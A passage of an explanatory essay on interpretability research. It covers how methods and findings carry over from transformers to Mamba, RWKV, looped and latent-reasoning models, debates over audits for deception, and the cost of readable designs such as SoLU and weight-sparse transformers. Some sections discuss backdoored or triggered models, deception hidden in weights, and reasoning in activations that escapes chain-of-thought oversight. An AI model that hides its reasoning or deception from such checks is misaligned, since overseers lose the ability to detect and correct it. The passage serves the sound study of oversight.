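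Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed the post and found its evidence weak. Image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but he argued that it is hard to be confident about this without knowing how the network constructs them. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. Neuroscientists struggle to recover people's concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain, even though those concepts are familiar to other people. Olah's team had by then published detailed work on circuits, but Filan did not expect its method of inspecting weights and neurons by hand to scale.

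If the conjecture is right, it weakens the case for starting early. Researchers who study a model at the bottom of the curve would learn about confused concepts that a better model will drop, so their findings would carry over poorly. Waiting for more capable models would make the work easier, until the concepts become unfamiliar. However, the conjecture is about capability, not about how many people use a model. Researchers can test it by comparing smaller and larger models.

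### How early findings might help later oversight

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists about twenty ways interpretability might reduce existential risk from AI. Several connect current research to the oversight of later models.

The most direct use of interpretability is an audit, in which a company looks inside a model for dangerous tendencies before releasing it and, if it finds any, discards the model and trains another. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A colleague then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Nanda considers a search for deception a much lower bar than a full audit, because finding a few relevant features or circuits might be enough.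 Both require tools that work on a model that does not yet exist, so they depend heavily on earlier work carrying over to new models.

Early findings could also improve design. Olah hoped that developers would choose designs because they understood why those designs worked, instead of trying many and keeping whatever scored best. He compared the field today to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not know what to worry about in a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when the analysis is missing. Developers can only improve a design they are still able to change, so entrenchment would make early work less valuable for this purpose, at least where the changes require new chips or software.

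Norms and regulation depend less on whether findings carry over to new architectures. Nanda suggests that if interpretability becomes easier, people may come to expect companies to examine a model's internals before deployment, and regulators may be able to write stricter rules because they have tools to check compliance. A legal duty to inspect could outlast several architectures, since the law would not have to refer to the components of any one of them. But the duty would achieve little if the available tools failed on the new design. A small discussion group that Nanda organised ranked 19 ways interpretability might help, placing the search for deception second, full audits third, norms twelfth and regulation second to last. Nanda warned against taking these quick ratings seriously.

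### Objections to relying on interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a reply to Nanda's list, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that other methods would probably work better for almost any purpose on the list. To find out whether a model can deceive, for example, researchers can question it or test it in situations that encourage deception. Nanda had cited induction heads as evidence that interpretability could help predict future systems, because models acquire them suddenly during training. Segerie replied that ordinary performance measurements had already revealed the sudden improvement, and that interpretability had explained it afterwards.

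He also doubted that a complete list of a model's features would show whether it was safe. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. Deception may not correspond to any single feature, since it can result from harmless parts working together. A model might also form a plan to deceive only when an opportunity arises, so an earlier inspection would find no such plan. If these objections hold, even findings that carried over perfectly could not support an audit.

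Under Segerie's alternative, developers would also act early, but on the choice of design. He wanted them to favour systems that reason in text people can read, so that overseers would have less need to decode activations. In a later review of his post, he raised concern about a proposal from Meta for transformers that reason in their internal activations. On his view, keeping such designs from becoming established is more urgent than decoding the current ones.

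In reply, Richard Ngo argued that nobody can list the uses of a scientific breakthrough in advance, just as people could not have described the applications of electricity before they knew what it was. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said he saw interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety methods could build on. Abram Demski observed that unimpressive results so far do not rule out better work. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. These replies are more convincing as a case for basic research whose uses are still unknown than as a reason to expect a working audit by any particular date.

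Ryan Greenblatt was more sceptical, at least about explaining models part by part. He thought this would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and estimated that a sufficient explanation of a model with a trillion weights would run to at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. A team that could reuse most of those pages for the next model might keep up with new releases, but it would probably fall behind if it had to start again each time.

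Segerie partly changed his mind in the later review. He admitted that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he had given too little weight to scientific understanding for its own sake. He was also surprised by how well simple probes generalised in predicting when models with a hidden trigger would misbehave. But he still could not name a mechanistic method that beat more traditional ones at a practical task on a realistic model. He now thought it slightly too strong to call auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", but he thought auditing without interpretability was much simpler.

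Nanda also became less optimistic. He had once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more intelligent than people, but in 2025 he argued that this was unlikely. Current tools miss some features, and researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check their explanations against. Proving that something is absent is harder still, because a researcher who understands 99% of a model may have missed the part that produces deception. He expected tests of outward behaviour to fall short as well, and recommended combining them with interpretability, because a probe takes little compute and can catch some of what other checks miss. He acknowledged that large numbers of AI researchers might achieve breakthroughs he could not foresee.

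This lowers the standard that early work has to meet. If interpretability had to guarantee safety by itself, losing 20% of its findings at each change of architecture might make it fail. As one check among several, it can still help even when much of the earlier knowledge is lost. But it also needs money and staff that could go to the other checks, and waiting for a settled architecture looks more attractive if most of the benefit comes from simple probes that researchers can fit to any new model.

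Judging interpretability by its immediate usefulness could reduce how much of the work carries over to later models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers must compete with methods that only observe behaviour, the work that survives is whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. A method tuned to win on one model may help little with the next, whereas an explanation of why networks form certain circuits might apply to many. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers the opposing view that, in a young field, it is more efficient to keep improving models and gather evidence along the way than to stop and look for deeper theories. That view is most convincing if architectures change often and little carries over.

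Another objection is that a network could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible computation could distinguish it from harmless randomness in the weights. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that this is likely to be possible in nearly all present and future architectures, but argues that training produces only a special class of algorithms, which are far from maximally hidden. It expects the same of future designs. If so, decoding would remain possible after the architecture changed, even if researchers had to repeat much of the work.

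### Findings that also speed up capabilities

Knowing how a model works can help developers build a more powerful one. Segerie wrote in 2023 that understanding induction heads had led to better architectures, and that developers had made models run faster with a technique much like the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction at an intermediate layer. He expected such uses to come more easily than safety uses, because developers have clear measures of speed and performance but no comparable measure of safety.

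Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up progress somewhat. But he thought that designing models from an understanding of their internals was still far less effective than trial and error and automated search, so interpretability should bring substantial benefits before it accelerated capabilities. If designing from understanding eventually became more effective, he expected developers to adopt it as their normal way of working, which would also help safety. Raymond Arnold, commenting on Hubinger's post, raised a possibility that Olah's reply does not cover, that partial understanding might be enough to build a powerful system but not enough to make it safe. Shah answered that understanding normally helps people build what they intended, and that predictions of harm from partial understanding need more assumptions.

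In his later review, Segerie concluded that he had probably been wrong to call interpretability harmful on balance, since it had not significantly increased capabilities. He still would not be surprised if it led to a new kind of model that needed much less data. Such a discovery could also reduce the value of the research that produced it, because developers would have a reason to leave the architecture that researchers knew best. In the illustration, one more change of architecture destroys 20% of the accumulated knowledge when t is 0.8 and 70% when t is 0.3.

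## Experiments on whether methods carry over to other architectures

The simple model of carry-over used a single fraction t for everything researchers know about an architecture, but experiments need to distinguish between methods, findings and trained artefacts. A method carries over if it works on a new network, even if researchers must refit it from scratch. A finding carries over if it also holds for the new network. A trained artefact, such as a fitted probe, carries over only if it works on the new network unchanged.

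### Three methods on recurrent models

In a transformer, each token can draw on all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, and updates it at every token. By 2024 two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, performed about as well as transformers of the same size. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took three interpretability methods developed on transformers and applied them to both designs.

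The first method, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs. Paulo and colleagues took pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter. One letter matched a behaviour, such as resisting being changed, and the other did not. They averaged the activations at the answer letter over each group and subtracted:

v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite)

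They then added v to the stream, usually multiplied by a number between −3 and 3, and measured how much the probability of the behaviour changed. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion weights trained on the same text. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it had little or no effect on several, including sycophancy and refusal. A larger RWKV model responded less than Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more consistently. For all four models, these figures come from whichever layer gave the largest effect, so they overstate the effect at a typical layer.

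Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Adding a vector to the state changed the model's behaviour, but steering both the state and the residual stream had only slightly more effect than steering just one of them.

The second method, the tuned lens, refines the logit lens, which decodes the stream at a middle layer as if it were the final one. Before decoding, the tuned lens applies a correction that researchers train separately for each layer:

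TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

On Mamba and RWKV, as on transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. It was less accurate on Mamba than on the other models at the same relative depth. Mamba uses the same embedding table for input and output tokens, so at the earliest layers the lens mostly decoded the current input token. Paulo and colleagues suspect that this shared table explains Mamba's lower accuracy. Developers can choose whether to share the table in both recurrent and non-recurrent models.

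For the third test, they trained Mamba and the transformer BTLM to give correct answers when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, using only questions where the Alice and Bob answers differed. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over eleven tasks, a probe based on the difference between average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69.

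The two architectures look similar throughout, apart from one figure that is probably a copying error. The paper's main table shows a much larger advantage for Mamba on one type of probe, 0.76 against the transformer's 0.52. But the transformer's scores on the individual tasks, listed in the appendix, average 0.71, and 0.52 is its score on just one of them, squaring numbers.

Probes also failed on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On Mamba, logistic regression scored 0.97 for judging sentiment but 0.46 for modular addition and 0.50 for squaring. Its scores on the transformer were also close to chance for those two tasks, at 0.55 and 0.48, so Mamba's recurrent design is probably not the cause. Detection of prompts that put the model into its error-making mode was slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

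All three methods read from or write to the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV both have. The methods' success is therefore only weak evidence that they would work on a future architecture without a residual stream, or that methods that depend on what happens inside a layer would carry over.

### Methods that needed rebuilding

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method of the latter sort. It starts from a model's output and works backwards, dividing the credit among the parts of each layer until every input word has a share. At each layer the shares must add up to the same total. If they don't, the method has overstated or understated the contribution of some words.

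Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found three places in Mamba where the credit assigned to the inputs no longer sums to the output. One is a gate that multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. In a one-number version, the gate computes y = x · x, so an input of 3 gives an output of 9. The basic form of the method multiplies the input by the slope of the output, which is 6 here, and so assigns 18 units of credit instead of 9. *MambaLRP* fixes this by treating half of the gate's output as a constant, which halves the slope and brings the credit back to 9.

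After similar repairs at the other two places, the totals matched the model's output much more closely, and the explanations were far better than those from the old method applied unchanged. The repairs are simple to program. But without them, the method would still have produced a plausible-looking list of important words on Mamba. When a method only partly works on a new architecture, researchers may not notice unless they have a property to check, such as whether the totals match the output.

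Circuit tools also depend on how a network's parts connect. In transformers, one of the best-studied circuits completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes how, in the small transformer GPT-2, certain attention heads supply the right name while others suppress the wrong one. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes another group of heads that makes the right answer less likely. Mamba has no attention heads, so these descriptions can't apply to it as they stand.

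Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the corresponding circuit in a Mamba model with 370 million weights and 48 layers. The model solved about 96% of their prompts, which were slightly harder because they named three people. Their main technique was to replace some of the model's activations on one prompt with those from the same prompt with a name changed. If the answer changed, the replaced activations mattered. The results suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important.

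Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had to adapt the next step to Mamba, which uses its state and a short convolution instead of attention to move information between tokens. The convolution mixes each position with the few before it and feeds the result into the state, so they could block both paths by interfering at the convolution's input. They blocked every layer, then unblocked one at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layer 39 was in every resulting set of unblocked layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them.

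They also averaged the layer 39 activations that represented each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer to the desired name more than 95% of the time. Automatic tools for finding circuits also worked, and one produced a reduced network that still answered 88% of new prompts correctly.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out what earlier layers do to the names, how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer, or why the convolution stores each name one position late. Their tools located an important part of the computation, but understanding its purpose still took manual work, as it had in GPT-2.

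### Matching features across two designs

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) investigated whether findings carry over between architectures. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and of a Mamba model of similar size. Both models used the same training text and tokenizer, so neither of these could explain differences between them.

They then ran a million tokens through both models and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every feature i in Pythia, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose responses rose and fell most similarly:

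score(i) = maximum over j of correlation(Pythia feature i, Mamba feature j)

A score of 1 means the two features respond in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means even the best match is unrelated. The average was 0.74. To interpret this number, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller changes to see how well features match when the architecture stays the same.

| What differed between the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
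|---|---|
| Only the training run of the autoencoder | 0.81 |
| The training run of the transformer as well | 0.76 |
| The architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score appeared even when both autoencoders were trained on the same network. Retraining the transformer from another random start lowered the average score by a further 0.05, and replacing it with Mamba lowered it by only another 0.02. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the retrained transformer. Choosing the best of several hundred thousand candidates raises scores, but chance is unlikely to explain the result, because the same search among individual neurons found almost no similarity.

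The result is less reassuring for complex features. Pairs with correlations close to 1 mostly represented something simple, such as a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex had lower correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that two complex features can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples, so a lower correlation may understate how similar they are. Still, the evidence is strongest for simple features, which safety researchers have least reason to look for. Sparse autoencoders also capture only some of a network's features, and rare ones that they miss might match less well.

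Wang and colleagues also found a version of the induction circuit in Mamba. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, Mamba's convolution combines the two words at the position after "Lovelace", and layer 17 writes the result into the state. When "Ada" appears again, the model retrieves "Lovelace" from the state. The algorithm therefore carries over even though Mamba lacks the heads that perform it in a transformer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-position delay for names, and neither team could explain it.

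These results suggest that researchers do not have to start again whenever the architecture changes. Those who knew the induction algorithm from transformers knew what to look for in Mamba, and they followed the search to a particular layer. This weakens the case for keeping an architecture so that knowledge can accumulate. But Mamba resembles a transformer, since each of its layers adds to a residual stream, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the two circuits were.

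### When one layer runs several times

Later experiments deal with designs that keep attention but use the layers differently. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) sorts most of these models into two families. Models like Ouro repeat the whole stack of layers. Models like Huginn have separate opening and closing layers and repeat only the layers in between, feeding the opening layers' output into the loop on every pass.

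In an ordinary transformer, "layer 20" identifies a set of weights and also a stage in the computation. In a looped model one set of weights works at many stages. If F stands for the repeated layers, the model computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

where t now counts passes. F stays the same, but h changes, so an attention head might collect names on the second pass and compare them on the fifth. A researcher who examined it on only one pass would then give it a label that was wrong on the other. A sparse autoencoder or probe fitted to activations from one pass could fail on another for the same reason.

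Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested two ways of decoding Huginn's intermediate activations while it solved simple arithmetic problems. Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and consists of two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers, so with 16 passes through the repeated layers it performs 68 layer steps. The first method, the logit lens, gave sensible numbers after each of the first three repeated layers, but words such as "friendships" and "impulse" after the fourth. The second method, which decodes activations through the model's own closing layers, gave digits after the fourth repeated layer but almost none after the first two.

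The activations after the fourth layer were therefore readable, but only with the right decoder. In an ordinary transformer, predictions usually become steadily more accurate with depth, which lets researchers compare layers on one scale. In Huginn, the decoded predictions swung back and forth on every pass, so researchers must check each layer separately before trusting a lens on it.

Lu and colleagues also looked for step-by-step reasoning. A model that solves 2 × 3 + 1 in steps should reach 6 before 7, so they tracked how highly the decoded predictions ranked each number. On 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate and final results rose in rank quickly and together, although their order reversed around the sixth pass. This gives little sign of separate steps, but a lens that reads single tokens might miss reasoning spread across many activations. The extra passes did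 not replace written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, increasing the passes from 4 to 32 raised accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, while letting the model write out its reasoning gave at least 24.9%.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that one set of weights can perform different computations. They trained small looped transformers to follow a path through a network of points and report the point reached after eight steps. The same model moved mainly one step per pass through the loop on some problems and mainly two on others.

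Wu and colleagues then froze the weights and inserted a simple adjustment between two passes, trained to make the next pass move either one step or two. Without an adjustment, the pass moved one step in 48% of cases. The one-step adjustment raised this to 99.6%, and the two-step adjustment moved the pass two steps in 98% of cases. Wu and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention. In Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion weights, they used a task in which people pass a letter from one to another. Copying only the attention patterns of sixteen heads from an adjusted run into an unadjusted one raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256, compared with 251 for the full adjustment.

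The same experiment therefore shows that this kind of copying, which researchers developed on ordinary transformers, can also identify how a looped model selects its next step. Its findings must be more specific, however, because a description of a head has to include the activations that enter it. Control also weakened when Wu and colleagues reused the adjustments over several passes. By the eighth pass, mixed sequences reached the right target only 10% of the time.

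Other looped models behave more regularly. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, followed the activations of four models over many passes. In three of them, each layer soon produced nearly the same activations on every pass. A rule for a single number illustrates how this can happen:

x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t) + 3

Starting from 0, the values are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and they approach 6. Any other starting value also leads to 6, because each pass halves the remaining distance. The 3 corresponds to the original input, which the three stable models receive again on every pass. In one of them, a Llama model that researchers had converted into a looped model, the factor that corresponds to 0.5 is 0.48.

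A researcher might label a layer of such a model once and use the label for all later passes. Ouro, the fourth model, does not feed in its input again, and its activations kept drifting, but each layer's attention patterns remained similar over the first eight passes. Blayney and colleagues measured broad properties, such as how widely a layer spreads its attention, whereas Wu and colleagues tracked which item the model retrieved. The two sets of results are compatible because a layer can keep the same general function while the details of its computation change.

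Adding experts complicates this again. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative feed-forward parts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* reports that when experts were added to the Huginn design, the model selected different experts on different passes. Two passes through the same layer then use partly different weights. The router's choices could help researchers see what changes between passes, but they would still have to find out what each expert does.

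### Reasoning in activations instead of text

Another group of models replaces the written chain of thought with a series of activations. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes two versions. Coconut feeds the model's final activations back in as the next input, without turning them into a word. CODI does the same, but also trains the model so that its activations at certain points match those of a model that writes out its reasoning.

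If a model reasons in latent steps instead of text, an overseer who relied on reading its chain of thought would need interpretability to recover the reasoning. This may not be possible. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) notes that Coconut's training rewards latent steps for helping to produce the right output and does not tie them to readable meanings.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compared the activations of a latent reasoning model with those of an equivalent model that wrote its steps out, and found them highly similar. This is encouraging, but similarity does not establish that a model uses the steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) found that on logic problems, models could almost always reach the same answers without the hidden reasoning. Decoding that reasoning would then describe steps that did not affect the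 answer.

Where the hidden steps did matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover the reference solution from them in up to 65% to 93% of the cases that the models answered correctly. They also developed a way to decode and verify reasoning without knowing the solution beforehand, which succeeded for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a serious gap, because an overseer most needs an explanation when something has gone wrong. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that a failure to decode any reasoning could itself be a sign that the answer is unreliable.

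### Carry-over between versions of one model

Companies replace models more often than they replace architectures, so carry-over between versions matters more in practice. How much carry-over to expect depends on how developers made the new version. If they trained it from a new random start, its features share no particular order with the old version's. The comparison of two Pythia models found good matches for many features, but researchers had to search for them.

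Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so more findings about the original model should still hold. The converted Llama model is an encouraging example. Its developers changed its structure as well as training it further, but Blayney and colleagues found that it kept the broad stages of the original. The opening and closing layers still handled the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones.

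Trained artefacts are more fragile. A sparse autoencoder fitted before chat training and reused afterwards could reconstruct ordinary text well and still miss what that training added, as the missing refusal feature that Sharkey and colleagues describe suggests. Its average score over all text would barely drop.

Paulo and colleagues fitted the probes for Alice and Bob after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether an old probe still works on a new version of a model. They do show that a probe can keep working when the prompt changes and the model's answers become misleading. To test whether a probe survives an update, a developer would apply it to the new version without refitting it, then compare it with a freshly fitted one. This takes little time for a property with plenty of labelled examples, and refitting restores any lost accuracy. Reliable labelled examples of deception are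 scarce, so the developer might be unable to test the old probe well or fit a new one.

Training can also change a finding when the architecture stays the same. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of looped models that differed in whether training also supervised the intermediate passes. This difference affected which steps the researchers could later select with their adjustments. So a developer who changes only the training method may invalidate part of an earlier explanation.

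### From small open models to frontier products

These experiments show that several methods do not depend on attention, and a single failure, such as that of the unrepaired relevance method, is enough to show that a method is not universal. But the models have only about 0.1 to 7 billion weights, so the experiments cannot provide a value of t for the most capable models. For example, the similarity of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba is an average in which no particular kind of knowledge dominates, and the complex features that matched less well may matter more in a capable system.

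The tasks also had known answers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could tell when they had found the right layer because they knew which name was correct. Paulo and colleagues knew when their models were giving false answers because they had trained the models to give them. A probe that recovers knowledge under those conditions may not find deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

Most of the experiments changed one part of the design at a time, but a commercial developer might combine looping, mixture-of-experts layers and a new form of attention in one release. Text-diffusion models, which revise many tokens at once, would be a harder test because the logit lens and tuned lens assume next-token prediction, and a feature could mean different things early and late in the revision. Barez and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

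Adapting tools to a small model can require little hardware. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran all their experiments on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. But they could do so only because Mamba's weights were public. When a company changes the architecture of a closed model, only the company and those it gives access to can check whether the old tools still work.

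## Experiments on what a more readable architecture costs

Researchers can measure some of the drawbacks of switching to a more readable architecture by training a network meant to be readable alongside a standard one. They can measure how much worse the readable network predicts at the same size, or how much extra size or computing time it needs to predict equally well. Neither measurement includes what a company would spend on new software or on retraining its staff.

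### Softmax linear units

Anthropic made an early attempt in 2022, when sparse autoencoders were not yet a standard tool for language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed one function in the transformer's feed-forward part. Each neuron there passes its input x through an activation function, which determines how strongly it responds. A common choice, GeLU, treats every neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

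GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. When each neuron's input is multiplied by its share, four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 produce about 2, 0, 2 and 0, while four with inputs of 1 produce only a quarter each. A feature keeps nearly all its strength if it is concentrated in one neuron but loses most of it if it is spread over many. This creates pressure during training to give features their own neurons.

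Models that used SoLU alone performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues closed the gap by adding a normalisation step after SoLU. With this step, models of 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion weights, performed as well as standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

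To measure readability, team members looked at the texts that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team examined 60 neurons per model, so the gain at 64 layers amounts to about five neurons and could be due to chance.

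The normalisation step also brought back some of the problem. It subtracts the average from a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. SoLU shrinks inputs of 1, 0, 1 and 0 to about 0.37, 0, 0.37 and 0, but normalisation turns these into 1, −1, 1 and −1, the same result as for inputs of 4, 0, 4 and 0. A spread-out feature can therefore look negligible in the SoLU outputs but still reach the rest of the network at full strength.

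Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand, and among weak responses, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal, but the result fitted their suspicion that SoLU made some features easier to see and others harder. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their readability measure, because a neuron's strongest responses are a poor guide to its weaker ones.

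The version of SoLU that hid less reduced the model's effective size by 30–50%, while the version that barely reduced it probably hid features. The following year, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer after training. Its team also worked at Anthropic and included several people who had worked on SoLU.

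### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many parts of the stream.

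Training starts with a dense network. After each update, a program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. At most points in the computation, the models also keep only about a quarter of their activations.

Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to every unit, such as a neuron or a single channel of an attention head. They trained the switches to leave on as few units as possible while the model still did the task well. The units left on form the circuit, and the others are frozen at their average activation over the training data.

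One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, the first feed-forward layer produces two signals. One is positive for either type of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
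3. A positive copy makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative copy makes it predict a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly trace them without knowing the task in advance.

Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only a circuit's units, performance on the task fell sharply.

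They also used a circuit to predict mistakes on another task, deciding how many brackets close a list. The answer depends on whether the list sits inside another one. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a circuit's small size, since a small circuit can still be misleading.

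Other parts of the models were harder to read. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each analysis took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion at the same price for computation. Elhage and colleagues had doubted that companies would pay even a few million dollars more for a readable model that performed no better.

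Enlarging the network with the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The team accepted this penalty to get very clean circuits to study, so it isn't an estimate of the smallest penalty needed to build a readable language model. A post about the project, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach".

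### Whether the circuits match the network

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. Pruning could cause this mismatch. It changes the network by freezing most of its units, and it keeps any small set of units that gives the right answers, even if the intact model computes those answers differently.

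Gao and colleagues acknowledged that freezing units at their averages is a lenient test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit's activation with its values from other inputs, and in early trials their circuits did much worse on it. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because the mistake it predicted also appeared in the unpruned model. If many of the other circuits are partly products of pruning, the real gain in readability is smaller than the factor of 16, while the compute required stays the same.

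Some of the gain in interpretability doesn't depend on task circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse coding models and in a sparse model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, unlike in the dense models used for comparison.

### Ways to avoid the switch

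A sparse model could also help people read a dense one that is already in use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with a pair of translators before each attention and feed-forward block that convert activations between the two models. They took a prompt containing a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to resemble the signal for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

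If this worked on large models, a developer could keep its dense model as the product, and the only added expense would be a sparse companion model used to interpret it. A companion that covered everything a frontier model does would still be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. Two small edits to a four-layer model are very early evidence that this is possible.

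Sparse attention is a less demanding modification because the developer keeps the existing model, which needs only some extra training. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tuned a trained language model so that each token drew on only a few others in each attention head. Performance stayed close to the original, and maps of how features influence one another became simpler. Researchers would still need to explain the feed-forward neurons.

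Ordinary models may also be more readable than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. This weakens one reason for changing the architecture. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand if each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

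### Other readable designs

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited how many neurons can be active. They trained their main model, which has five layers, on short children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons but passes on only the eight strongest responses for each token. To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of it from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate it. Guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well.

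That dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the readable design had to be eight times as wide to match its performance. The readability came mainly from limiting how many neurons were active, since a dense model with the same 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 0.667. The circuits behind individual predictions were also small, with a median of 12 neurons.

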